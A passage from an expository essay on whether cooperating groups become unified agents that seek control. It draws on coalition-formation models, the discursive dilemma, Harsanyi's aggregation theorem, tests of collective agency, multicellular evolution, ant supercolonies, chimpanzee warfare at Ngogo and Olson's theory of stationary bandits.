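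Insecurity therefore favours large groups in this model, as people who expect competition to produce coalitions that seek control would predict. But countries in the model grow without conquest, because people agree to join a larger country to be safer. A large state is thus weak evidence that someone set out to control outsiders.

The simple cost formula leaves out armies, rulers who profit from ruling, and trade. Spolaore mentions Aristotle, who thought that a populous state could hardly be governed well, and whose pupil Alexander the Great built one of the largest empires in history. A conqueror doesn't have to care much about how far his subjects are from the government. Trade matters because small countries do well if they can sell to the whole world, so open markets make small size less of a disadvantage, while trade barriers favour large countries.

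The value of *a* also changes over time. Spolaore notes that borders and public policies can change people's identities. For example, religion long divided the Low Countries, but language later became the more important division. A government might lower *a* by teaching its people a common language, which could hold together a country that was once too large. Favouring one group might raise *a*.

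### What drives each result

None of these models derives a desire for control from cooperation alone. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's players want a larger share of power from the outset, Axelrod's actors demand tribute whenever they find a weaker target, and Levine and Modica's most successful societies are expansionist by definition. The models are therefore more useful for the second step, whether groups keep growing, and there each result rests on a particular assumption:

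- **Stable coalitions can't merge and stay stable** because allies can't make binding promises (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin).
- **The weak expel the strong** because no single member has more than half of the power and the winners are safe from one another (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin).
- **Clusters keep rising and falling** because actors can reach distant targets only through their neighbours, and because fighting together commits them to one another's later wars (Axelrod).
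- **One society takes over a region for a long time** because conquered land makes the conqueror stronger, luck plays a small part and outsiders are weak (Levine and Modica's chapter).
- **A balance of power lasts** because outsiders who are hard to invade help whoever is losing (Levine and Modica's chapter).
- **The world has several countries instead of one** because people differ in what they want and have some say over borders (Alesina and Spolaore).

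## When a coalition has goals of its own

Axelrod's clusters can act together while doing only what their strongest member wants, so acting together isn't enough to make a coalition a group agent. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) lists some further requirements. The group must act flexibly as its goals require. Its members must accept the guidance of a spokesperson or of a common voice they have constructed. The group must also be able to make and keep commitments.

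A group whose members have goals doesn't necessarily have goals of its own. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit looks for systems in which Dennett's rule applies at two levels, so that ascribing goals helps to predict both the members and the whole. A review of the essay describes a case in which this fails. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both decide to toss. Each can have a good reason, since a player who expects the other to exploit any predictable choice does best by being unpredictable. But no goal of the pair could make two coin tosses its single best plan, because the value of tossing is an average over the four possible results, and the pair could do at least as well by choosing the best of those results directly.

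### How a court can reach a verdict that most of its judges reject

Suppose that three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. Under the law, he is liable only if his negligence caused the harm and he also had a duty of care towards the victim. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives these votes:

| | Caused the harm? | Duty of care? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
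| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the court votes on the verdict, the defendant is not liable. If it votes on the two questions and applies the law to the answers, he is liable, even though two of the three judges think he isn't. Pettit, who developed the idea with fellow philosopher Christian List, calls this the discursive dilemma. It arises when a majority answers yes to each question but only a minority answers yes to both. If the three judges answered by tossing coins, it would happen in 6 cases out of 64, or about 9 percent. The chance approaches 25 percent for a very large panel.

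A group can even adopt something that all its members reject. In another of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But two of the three accept each point, so a chairperson who takes a vote on each point and draws the conclusion will announce that the workers have approved the sacrifice.

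They could avoid this by voting only on the final question. Pettit argues that a group with a lasting purpose can't always do so, because its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide later. Suppose that a political party promises in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on other spending. Its three members want the following:

| | Raise taxes? | More for defence? | More for other things? |
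|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | No |
| Member B | No | No | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the party can't borrow, it can't do everything the majority wants. It can refuse the extra spending or take back one of its promises, but either way it ends up with a position most of its members reject. If it kept all three positions, voters would laugh at it, and its actions would work against one another. If it took back promises whenever its positions conflicted, nobody would rely on them. So Pettit expects such groups to let past decisions settle many new ones, whatever their members now think.

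Better voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that if a group must answer every question, no rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent answers. Requiring unanimity would prevent contradictions but leave many questions unanswered.

Pettit concludes that groups which enforce consistency in this way have minds of their own. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests the argument empirically and disputes his conclusion. It finds no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, only slight evidence that we expect more rationality from a person than from a majority vote. On this reading, the dilemma is a problem in designing institutions and doesn't show that group minds exist.

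Other critics point out that members vote strategically. Judge A wants the defendant to go free. If the votes on the two questions decide the case, A can get this result by pretending to doubt that the defendant caused the harm. Someone who treated the court as a single mind would see a change in its beliefs but not that A had deliberately caused it.

The dilemma shows that a group's position can differ from that of every member. But anyone who knows the votes and the voting rule can predict the verdict without ascribing beliefs to the court. The case for treating the court as a group agent is stronger after years of rulings, when the judges have changed and the court's past decisions are the best guide to its next verdict.

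### Adding up what the members want

A group agent also needs goals, and in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how they must relate to its members' goals. He assumed that each member, and the group as a whole, maximizes expected utility, meaning that it gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. He also assumed that the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

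In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this is a poor description of a coalition. In his example, Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. Suppose they have ten cakes and give Alice's utility a weight of 0.6 and Bob's 0.4. If Alice gets *a* cakes, the group's utility is

0.6*a* + 0.4(10 − *a*) = 4 + 0.2*a*

If Alice has the larger weight, the weighted sum is highest when she gets all ten cakes. If Bob has the larger weight, he gets all ten. If the weights are equal, the total is 5 however they divide the cakes, so the group is indifferent, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to give everything to one of them. The sum can't represent a preference for being fair to both. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers a lottery to its best prize,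 and the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

Critics reply that the problem arises because Alice and Bob have unusual tastes. Most people value a tenth cake less than a first. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give each of them five, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about 6.9. Even with the tastes Ngo gives them, a lopsided deal can appeal to both before they know whom it will favor. Suppose their joint budget buys 12 cakes for whoever turns out to be cheaper to supply, or 10 for the other. If each is equally likely to be the cheaper one, agreeing to spend everything on that person gives each an average of 6 cakes, while splitting the budget gives each an average of 5.5.

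Ngo accepts this but doubts that such a pact would survive. Alice and Bob both have a reason to lie about their costs, and whoever learns that they will get no cake has a reason to leave. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to her. The example shows how much the members would have to know about one another, and how much they would have to enforce, before they could act on a weighted sum, but it doesn't refute Harsanyi's theorem.

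Another objection is that competent partners would never settle for a deal when another would make them both better off. In general, the deals that can't be improved in this way are those that maximize some weighted sum of the partners' payoffs. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents a dispute over whether real groups reach such deals. Suppose that one plan gives Alice 3 and costs Bob 1, while another gives Bob 3 and costs Alice 1. If each has a veto and they vote on one plan at a time, they reject both, although adopting both would give each of them 2. Nobody can lure such a group into a series of trades that leaves it worse off, but it passes up guaranteed gains. One speaker expects capable members to find the package deal. The other thinks that systems of agents generally don't act like a single agent.

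### Rules that nobody gains by cheating

Ngo instead thinks of a coalition as a decision procedure that each member does best by following honestly. Economists call such a procedure "incentive-compatible". A well-known example is "I cut, you choose", in which Bob cuts a cake and Alice picks a piece. If Bob cuts it into pieces of 70 and 30 percent, Alice takes the larger one, so he does best to cut it in half. The procedure works without anyone having to ask them what they want or trust their answers.

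The group can use many other simple procedures, such as putting each member in charge of one kind of decision or picking a member at random to make each decision. The Swiss cantons used a similar procedure when they rotated the bailiff's office in Baden. No canton had to foresee every dispute that might come up in the district, as long as it could count on getting its turn. Ngo thinks this is why agents who can't predict the future should bargain over how to make decisions instead of over every possible outcome.

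But he admits that a procedure like this may have no beliefs or goals, even though the members who use it do. We can explain how "I cut, you choose" divides a cake without assuming that anyone but Alice and Bob wants anything. A coalition organized this way could last for centuries and still not be a group agent.

Ngo hopes that more elaborate procedures would give the group beliefs and goals again. Members could bet on what will happen, bid for the right to carry out a plan, and vote on what the plans should achieve. The betting odds would serve as the group's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. He suspects that rational agents who bargained over procedures would often settle on something like these, but he describes the work as vague and tentative.

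For the vote, Ngo favours a random ballot, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two factions have half the votes each, and each gets 10 from its own favourite policy, nothing from the other's and 6 from a middle course. The lottery is worth 5 to each on average, so both do better if they both vote for the middle course. One drawback, Ngo notes, is that factions gain by starting from extreme positions, because the other side then concedes more.

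### Would one member take over?

Some critics expect such coalitions to become ordinary agents with a single utility function, because the members could pick a leader at random and follow the leader's goals from then on.

Ngo replies that picking a leader at random is very wasteful. He grants that coalitions can collapse, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but says that such countries tend to be overtaken by those that avoid it.

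The waste from choosing a leader at random depends on the members' preferences. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, splitting ten cakes gives Alice and Bob a utility of about 2.24 each, while tossing a coin for all ten gives each an average of only 1.58. But with the preferences in Ngo's example, the coin toss is worth five cakes to each, the same as an even split. Members also don't always get to choose, since in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, anyone with more than half of the power can expel the rest without asking them.

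The claim about dictatorships is a historical generalization, and one critic replies that democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century onwards. The critic expects democracies' advantage to disappear once AI can do most people's work, because a dictator would then lose little by ruling badly. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states that no longer need their citizens. If the critic is right, the coalitions that survive today may depend on conditions that won't last.

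### What sets the size of a group

Ngo wants a "scale-free" theory, one that would apply equally to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. Kulveit has a similar aim. He objects to theories in which people are agents but the result of their voting is something else, such as a contract, because such theories can't describe a group that is itself a member of a larger group.

One complaint about this approach is that it leaves out selection, which helps determine how large a cooperating group is and how far ahead it plans. Ants in a colony cooperate because they survive or die out together. A company can make a ten-year investment if no rival could bankrupt it in that time. A theory that treats every scale alike wouldn't explain why ants cooperate within colonies but not as a species. Selection alone doesn't explain how millions of people can build a country and start a space programme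 together. On this view, we also need to know how intelligent agents come to extend their values so far beyond the groups they evolved in.

*Fruit of Preterition*, a post written under Ngo's mentorship, tries to add selection to the theory. It argues that noisy selection on how genomes are organized can make evolution behave as if it looked ahead, and uses this to explain how coalitions of replicators become individuals. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, assumes that the parts of a mind understand their situation well enough to bargain. It concedes that this is plausible for large parts such as worldviews, but less so for smaller ones.

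### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn Dennett's rule into a formal test. It compares two models of the same group:

1. A detailed model includes every member and how each one responds to changes.
2. A simpler model treats the group as one decision-maker with one utility function.
3. A fixed translation matches changes in the detailed model, such as a change in one member's preferences, to changes in the simpler one.
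4. The simpler model is valid if, for every change that the translation covers, both models predict the same results.

The group is a collective agent if the simpler model is valid and, in that model, the group always makes the best choice according to its utility function. This definition alone is too easy to satisfy, because even a stone maximizes a utility function that values all outcomes equally, so Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behavior differs between at least some circumstances.

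Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor's only goal is to pick the action with the highest prediction. If one action brings a reward of 3 and another a reward of 5, the critic learns these values and the actor picks the second action. If the rewards are then swapped, the critic corrects its predictions and the actor switches to the first. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can be validly modeled as a single agent that maximizes reward, although neither part has that goal.

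They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who disagreed about how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. They compared the errors in these predictions with the errors from assuming that pollution would stay the same.

| How citizens decide | Error if each country is one agent | Error if nothing changes |
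|---|---|---|
| Voters pay for the costs that their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median choice wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under the first two rules, treating countries as agents removed 95 and 89 percent of the prediction error. When a random citizen decided, treating them as agents made the predictions worse. That rule is the same as Ngo's random ballot, so these countries least resembled agents under the method he proposes for giving a coalition goals. The comparison isn't entirely fair to him, because the simulated citizens couldn't agree on a compromise before voting, and a random choice is hard to predict under any model.

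The simulation is a proof of concept, and the researchers gave the countries the same type of utility function as their citizens. A country's goal is therefore a blend of what its citizens want, whereas the actor-critic pair's goal is new. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member ever changes its way of acting in response to changes elsewhere in the system, provided that the simpler model keeps all the information on which the group acts. A coalition whose members follow fixed rules whatever happens would therefore fail the test.

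### Do a group's goals include control?

These accounts don't imply that coalitions seek control. Harsanyi's theorem comes close to ruling out control as an end in itself. Under the theorem, a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, so if no member cares who rules the neighbours, the group doesn't either.

The discursive dilemma allows a group to seek control that no member wants. Suppose that a league goes to war only if its neighbour is dangerous, victory is likely and the losses would be bearable. If three delegates vote as the workers did, the league attacks even though all three oppose the war. But the opposite can happen just as easily. Suppose that danger, revenue and an old claim to the land are each sufficient reason for war. If each delegate accepts a different reason, all three want war, but each reason loses by two votes to one and the league stays at peace.

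Under Jørgensen and colleagues' test, any goal counts if it predicts what the group does, so a group that only wanted its neighbours to leave it alone could pass. But a group agent can plan, so instrumental convergence could apply to it. A group that keeps its decisions consistent for decades and honours its commitments can recognize that power would be useful and set out to get it. How much power would be useful depends on the group's purpose. A state that wants to be safe might have a use for its neighbours' land, but a court has none. Pettit notes that group agents usually form judgments and intentions only within the narrow area of their members' shared purposes.

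A group agent has a more direct reason to control its own members, since it can't act without them. Kulveit gives the example of a corporation that wants more loyal employees because loyalty would help it reach its other goals. He also wants a theory that can describe groups that gain agency at their members' expense. Pettit's workers are a mild case of this. Once they agree to let the votes on the three points decide, they all lose a pay rise that none of them wanted to give up.

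## Evidence from cells, insects and chimpanzees

An animal's cells have lost far more independence to their group than Pettit's workers did. A liver cell can't live outside the body, and its line ends when the body dies, though its distant ancestors fed and divided on their own. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a small number of such changes. In many of them, units that once reproduced independently could then reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

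Their list ran from the first chromosomes to human societies. Many biologists now use a narrower list, which counts only changes that produced a new kind of individual. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives four uncontroversial cases: the first cells, the first complex cells, multicellular life, and insect colonies in which most members don't breed. Human societies aren't on the narrower list because people can have children whatever happens to their state.

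A coalition that goes through such a transition stops being a coalition because its members can no longer leave. It also becomes the clearest kind of group agent. People predict what a dog will do, for example, without considering the interests of its individual cells. The first three of the four steps have therefore happened in a few lineages.

### Why few groups become individuals

West, Fisher and colleagues, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2015), divide the process into two stages. Individuals first form a cooperative group. The group then becomes a single organism, whose parts divide up the work, need one another and hardly compete. Few of the many groups that complete the first stage also complete the second. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* counts more than 50 separate origins of multicellularity, but only a few lineages, such as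 animals and land plants, have evolved large bodies with many kinds of cell.

Biologists usually explain this by relatedness. A gene that makes a cell sacrifice itself can spread only if the cells that benefit tend to carry the same gene. *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes two ways for cells to form a group. Daughter cells can stay attached to their mothers, which makes the group a clone, or separate cells can come together, in which case they probably differ genetically. Cells in a clone have almost nothing to gain by competing with each other, but free riders can exploit a mixed group.

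In 2013 Fisher, Cornwallis and West compared many multicellular species to see whether this difference matters. Species whose groups form clonally had more types of cell, and were more likely to have sterile cells and to have lost the ability to live as single cells. Relatedness predicts all of this, but a comparison between species can't rule out a third factor. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, examined one candidate, the environment, in 139 species from 14 independent origins. They tested an older idea that cells come together more often on land and stay together more often in water, and concluded that the environment affects how groups form. Part of the link between clonal groups and complexity could therefore reflect where the species live.

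In insects, having a single pair of parents keeps relatedness within a colony high, as a single founding cell does within a body. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with sterile workers evolved only where one female founded the colony after mating with one male and never mated again. A worker's average relatedness to her siblings is then one half, the same as to her own offspring, so she passes on more of her genes by helping her mother if this is even slightly more productive than breeding. If the mother had mated equally with two males, average relatedness to siblings would fall to three-eighths, and a worker would have to raise four siblings for every three offspring she gave up to break even.

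Unrelated partners can also make the transition. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* gives the example of the complex cell, which arose when one cell engulfed an unrelated one, the ancestor of our mitochondria. Mitochondria reach the next generation only through the mother's eggs, so a mitochondrion that ruins its host usually ruins its own chance of being passed on. This route is more relevant to states and firms, whose members are mostly unrelated. But it works only if the partners' fates are almost completely tied together, and members of a human alliance can usually survive its collapse.

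### What happens when an experimenter rewards size

The first stage is easy to reproduce. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), Ratcliff and colleagues started ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast. Every day they let the yeast settle and transferred only the fastest-sinking yeast to fresh liquid. Clumps sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over all ten populations. Later clusters evolved a higher rate of cell suicide. The dead cells act as weak points where a cluster can break, which lets it produce more offspring. Some cells therefore die while others reproduce.

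According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, yeast can begin growing in clusters through a single mutation that keeps daughter cells attached to their mothers, and this can happen within 7 days. Each fragment that breaks off traces back to a single cell, so a cluster is normally a clone. This way of growing keeps out unrelated free riders, so snowflake yeast needs no policing.

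In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (2023), Bozdag and colleagues continued the selection for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In populations that grew without using oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times larger, big enough to see with the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher. The cells had become longer and the clusters' branches had tangled, so a cluster held together even after many bonds between cells broke. Populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic.

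In all these experiments, the researchers made size an advantage. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that settling isn't meant to imitate any particular pressure in nature, though predation, for example, might sometimes favour large clusters. The yeast therefore shows how readily groups form and grow when size is an advantage, but not how often it is one. It offers little evidence for the third step, since a cluster has no obvious way to change its means when circumstances change, and none for the fourth, because it was the researchers who discarded the smaller clusters.

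Driscoll and Travisano (2017), in *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, found that clonal clusters of another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, gathered into larger, temporary groups that settled better than clusters did on their own. But fast-growing single cells also joined these groups and sank with them, gaining the benefits of size without the slower growth that came with building clusters. As in the multilevel selection condition, larger and more mixed groups gave free riders more opportunity.

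### Policing in hives and bodies

A group can have little conflict without much cooperation, as when two strangers ignore each other. The biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann therefore place groups on two axes, one for how much the members cooperate and another for how much conflict remains. They count a group as an organism to the extent that it has a lot of cooperation and little conflict. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out that this definition doesn't depend on how the members inherit their traits, so unrelated partners can qualify.

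A healthy human body has very high cooperation and very low conflict. A honeybee colony comes close. Its workers raise the queen's young and die defending the hive, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* has more conflict. Its cells live separately until food runs out, and then tens of thousands gather into a slug that crawls away and grows into a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk. When several clones mix, some put less than their share of cells into the stalk and more into the spores.

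*Contextual organismality* objects that plotting a group as a single point on such a graph leaves out how the group changes over time. Slime mould cells, for example, spend generations apart and then cooperate closely for a day or so.

Honeybees keep conflict low by eating one another's eggs. A queen mates with ten or more males, so most workers are half-sisters. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is

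1/8 + 1/(4*n*)

where *n* is the number of males the queen mated with, assuming that they fathered equal shares of the workers. With one male this is 3/8, so a worker would do better to leave her sisters' eggs alone. With ten males it is 0.15, and she does better by eating them and letting the queen's sons take their place. The bees that police the hive thus serve their own genetic interests. Queens began mating with many males only after workers had become specialized helpers, so the honeybee doesn't contradict the rule that sterile workers evolved under monogamy.

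Even genetically identical cells need policing, because cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA. A cell with a mutation that speeds up its division can outgrow its neighbours and harm the body, much as a free rider harms a group. Some genes stop damaged cells from dividing or cause them to die, and the immune system destroys many abnormal cells. Cancer develops when these defences fail, and about one person in five gets it in their lifetime. A tumour normally dies with its host, and each of the host's offspring starts from a single cell. But a few cancers can spread between animals, including one that Tasmanian devils pass on by biting each other.

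A larger body has more cells that can turn cancerous, yet elephants don't get more cancer than people. One likely reason is that elephants have about 20 copies of an important tumour-suppressing gene, while people have one. So growth doesn't have to lead to disorder if policing improves along with it.

This policing doesn't make a body seek control of outsiders. An oyster's cells cooperate about as closely as a farmer's, but the farmer keeps cattle and the oyster filters seawater. A transition can produce something with goals, but those goals depend on how it makes its living.

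### Ants that expand without a plan

Argentine ants, which have spread around the world in ships and cargo, form some of the largest cooperating groups known. Moffett (2019) reports that a single supercolony, a set of nests whose ants treat one another as nestmates, extends over 6,000 kilometres in Europe and 1,000 in California. An ant moved from one region to the other inspects its new nestmates briefly, if at all, and goes to work.

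Biologists map a supercolony by putting ants together to see whether they fight. Science News' *European Union for Ants* describes more than 1,000 such meetings between ants from 33 places in southern Europe. Most were peaceful, but certain pairings ended in lethal fights, showing that the region had two supercolonies. ScienceNordic reports that one of the ants dies within ten minutes in 98 percent of fights between supercolonies.

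The size of these groups puzzles biologists because relatedness between nestmates is effectively zero, as Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) found in *Evolution of supercolonies*. The paper proposes that selection removed much of the variation in the cues ants use to recognize strangers. Once neighbouring nests stopped fighting, they could put that effort into growth. The European ants had lost little genetic diversity in general, which counts against another explanation, that a handful of ants founded each population and left descendants too similar to tell apart.

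The supercolony can expand without a plan. Queens walk a short distance with some workers and start another nest, and people accidentally carry some of them across oceans. Laurent Keller, a biologist who studied the European ants, told Swissinfo that the ants can eliminate about 95 percent of other ant species and insects.

But the supercolonies don't merge with one another. *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* describes sharp, violent borders between them, where ants that have met the enemy before fight harder. In the laboratory, a shared diet made some ants less aggressive, but they still attacked, and in the field it had no significant effect. When researchers in the Japanese city of Nara tested groups of five ants against each other, ants from different parts of the city never fought. They scored at least 3.9 on an aggression index against ants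 from three foreign supercolonies, according to *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony*.

Growth on this scale is also rare, since only 15 to 20 of more than 12,000 known ant species form supercolonies. The setting matters as well as the species. The odorous house ant of North America usually lives in small colonies with one nest and one queen, but in cities it forms supercolonies with many nests and many queens (Buczkowski, Wang and Craig, 2023, *Behavioral assays reveal mechanisms of supercolony formation in odorous house ants*). Keller also doubts that supercolonies are stable in the long run, because selection should weaken workers' willingness to raise the young of queens they aren't related to. The European supercolonies are only about a century old, which is a short time to test that prediction.

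Argentine ants clearly form groups, and those groups keep growing where conditions allow. It is much less clear that they take the third step and become a single agent. A nest can be goal-directed, since it sends its workers elsewhere when food runs out, but no signal coordinates nests in Portugal with nests in Italy. Treating the whole supercolony as an agent adds nothing to what we can predict from the habits of its nests. The fourth step mostly fails, because the ants kill or starve their competitors instead of ruling them. Slave-making ants come closer to control. They steal young from other colonies, and the stolen ants grow up to feed and clean for their captors. But many slave-makers live in small colonies, so slave-making doesn't seem to result from large-scale cooperation.

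### Killing for land at Ngogo

Chimpanzees provide better evidence for the fourth step, because their raids look much more deliberate. At Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, males patrol the edge of their territory in single file, without stopping to eat or socialize. Between 1998 and 2008 they and others in their community killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups. Thirteen lived to the northeast, and Yong's *Chimpanzees murder for land* lists them as four adult males and nine youngsters. Mitani, Watts and Amsler's *Lethal intergroup aggression leads to territorial expansion in wild chimpanzees* reported in 2010 that the Ngogo chimpanzees had moved into this area the year before, adding 6.4 square kilometres, or 22 percent, to their territory.

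The expansion seems to have paid off. Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared the three years before it with three years after it, allowing time for pregnancies:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant dies before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Surviving offspring expected by a female who lives to 50 | 2.2 | 7.4 |

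More land meant more food and less competition for it within the group. Weaker neighbours may also have killed fewer infants. Since Ngogo males fathered all the offspring born in the community, the males who did most of the killing shared in the benefit.

Another possible explanation is that fruit had become more plentiful, as it had at Ngogo over the longer term. Wood and colleagues found that the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before. But they studied only one community and had no similar community that didn't expand to compare it with. The death rates also imply only about nine infant deaths across both periods. Infants' estimated risk of dying was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times would fit the data. The killing probably left the community better off, but we don't know by how much.

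The anthropologist Brian Ferguson rejects the idea that chimpanzees evolved to kill their neighbours. In *Anthropologist Demolishes Claim That War Is in Our Genes* (Horgan, 2025), he attributes intense violence to human disruption, such as feeding, disease and loss of habitat, and some other killings to status rivalry. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) had tested the role of human disruption in 18 chimpanzee communities. Killing was more common where there were more males and a denser population. A model based on these two factors had 6.8 times as much support as one based on human impact. The researchers recorded no killings at the site that people had altered most, and the highest rate at Ngogo, where nobody had fed the chimpanzees and no settlements bordered their territory.

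The evidence against Ferguson is good but not decisive. Without the data from Ngogo, only the effect of density remained clear, and adding suspected killings or data on bonobos changed the results again. Ferguson also says that a series of warlike killings has occurred only twice in nearly 500 years of observation. That is compatible with the count by Wilson and colleagues, who found 62 observed or inferred killings between communities in 426 years of study, or about one per community every seven years.

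When chimpanzees kill members of other communities, they rarely take much risk. Attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. This suggests that males attack outsiders whenever they can do so safely and that land becomes available as a result, which is a simpler explanation than a plan to conquer it. The males may also be seeking mates, since a larger territory could attract females. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Land grab* reports that the researchers at Ngogo don't know how fully the chimpanzees understand what they are doing.

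Patrols do require cooperation. Watts and Mitani, in *Boundary patrols and intergroup encounters in wild chimpanzees*, point out that patrols take time and energy and carry some risk, so each male might be tempted to leave them to the others. But overcoming this temptation doesn't make a community a group agent if its males' separate interests explain the raids equally well. The raids also gave the Ngogo chimpanzees only a limited form of control. They decided who could feed on the land they took, but they didn't make surviving neighbours work for them or pay tribute.

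Bonobos are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are, and they also live in groups with several males and females. But *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* notes that their groups often spend long periods together, although they sometimes fight and one fight was deadly. Cooperation within a group is therefore not enough to produce regular killing between groups, even in a species very similar to chimpanzees.

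### When the winners split

The community that won land in 2009 later split into two hostile groups. At its peak, its nearly 200 members belonged to different clusters but mated, hunted and patrolled together. On 24 June 2015, members of the Western cluster heard other chimpanzees nearby, fell silent and touched one another as if for reassurance. Then they fled, and the Central cluster chased them. KIOS's *What a chimpanzee 'civil war' can teach us about how societies fall* (2026) reports that the two clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks. By 2018 they were separate groups with separate territories.

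*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) records 24 attacks by one group on the other over the following seven years. The attackers killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the Central group's death rate from these attacks at more than 30 times the median for killings between chimpanzee groups.

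The attackers, the Western group, were outnumbered. University of Texas at Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* puts them at 83 at the time of the split, against 107 in the Central group, and they had only about 10 mature males to the Central group's 30. But they were more cohesive, according to Kevin Lee, a researcher quoted in Arizona State University's *Rare, violent rift discovered in Ngogo chimpanzee group from 'Chimp Empire'* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* reports that the Western group has since overtaken its rival in both numbers and territory, apparently without losing a member in the fighting. Here a group that cooperated better beat one that should have been stronger, but this is only one example, and researchers already knew which group was winning when they described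 it as cohesive.

The split is also evidence against steady growth. Researchers have documented only one similar case, at Gombe in Tanzania in the 1970s, where people had been feeding the chimpanzees. Genetic evidence suggests that such splits happen about once every 500 years, but Ngogo was the largest known chimpanzee community.

Several males who may have connected the clusters died in 2014, and the male hierarchy changed the next year. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 comparison, told Mongabay that competition for food or territory might explain why relationships broke down. Sandel suspects that food wasn't short. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The largest known group of wild chimpanzees splits up*, the psychologist Miquel Llorente suggests that the disadvantages of keeping such a large group together may have come to outweigh the benefits. Humans also had some influence, since a respiratory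 disease they had brought in killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017, after the clusters had begun to separate but before the killing started.

Conquest may have led to more births, and the larger community may have been harder to hold together. If growth helped to break it up, it probably did so by straining food supplies or social ties, since there were no more adult males competing for rank than before. Down To Earth's *When bonds break* reports that the number of mature males stayed at around 40 from 1998 to 2014, and infants born after the expansion were no more than about five years old when the clusters fell out.

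## Evidence from states and empires

The Ngogo chimpanzees took their neighbours' land but had no use for the neighbours themselves. Human conquerors often want the people as well, because people can produce a surplus and hand it over. Theories about the origin of states offer explanations for why armed men would stay and rule a population instead of robbing it, and why the population doesn't leave.

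### From robbery to tax

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why robbers might become rulers. A "roving bandit" takes everything and moves on, so villagers who expect one have little reason to grow a surplus. A "stationary bandit" keeps rivals out and takes a regular share, which gives the villagers a reason to work.

Suppose villagers grow 100 × (1 − *t*) sacks when they expect the bandit to take a share *t* of their harvest. The bandit then gets 100*t*(1 − *t*) sacks. He gets the most by taking half, in which case the villagers grow 50 sacks and he gets 25. If they expected him to take the whole harvest, they would grow nothing.

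This works only if the bandit expects to stay. Once 50 sacks are in the barns, he could seize them all, but he would never get another harvest. If he has a 90 percent chance each year of staying in charge for the next, taxing brings him 250 sacks on average, so he does better to tax. If the chance is 20 percent, taxing brings him only about 31, so he does better to take the 50.

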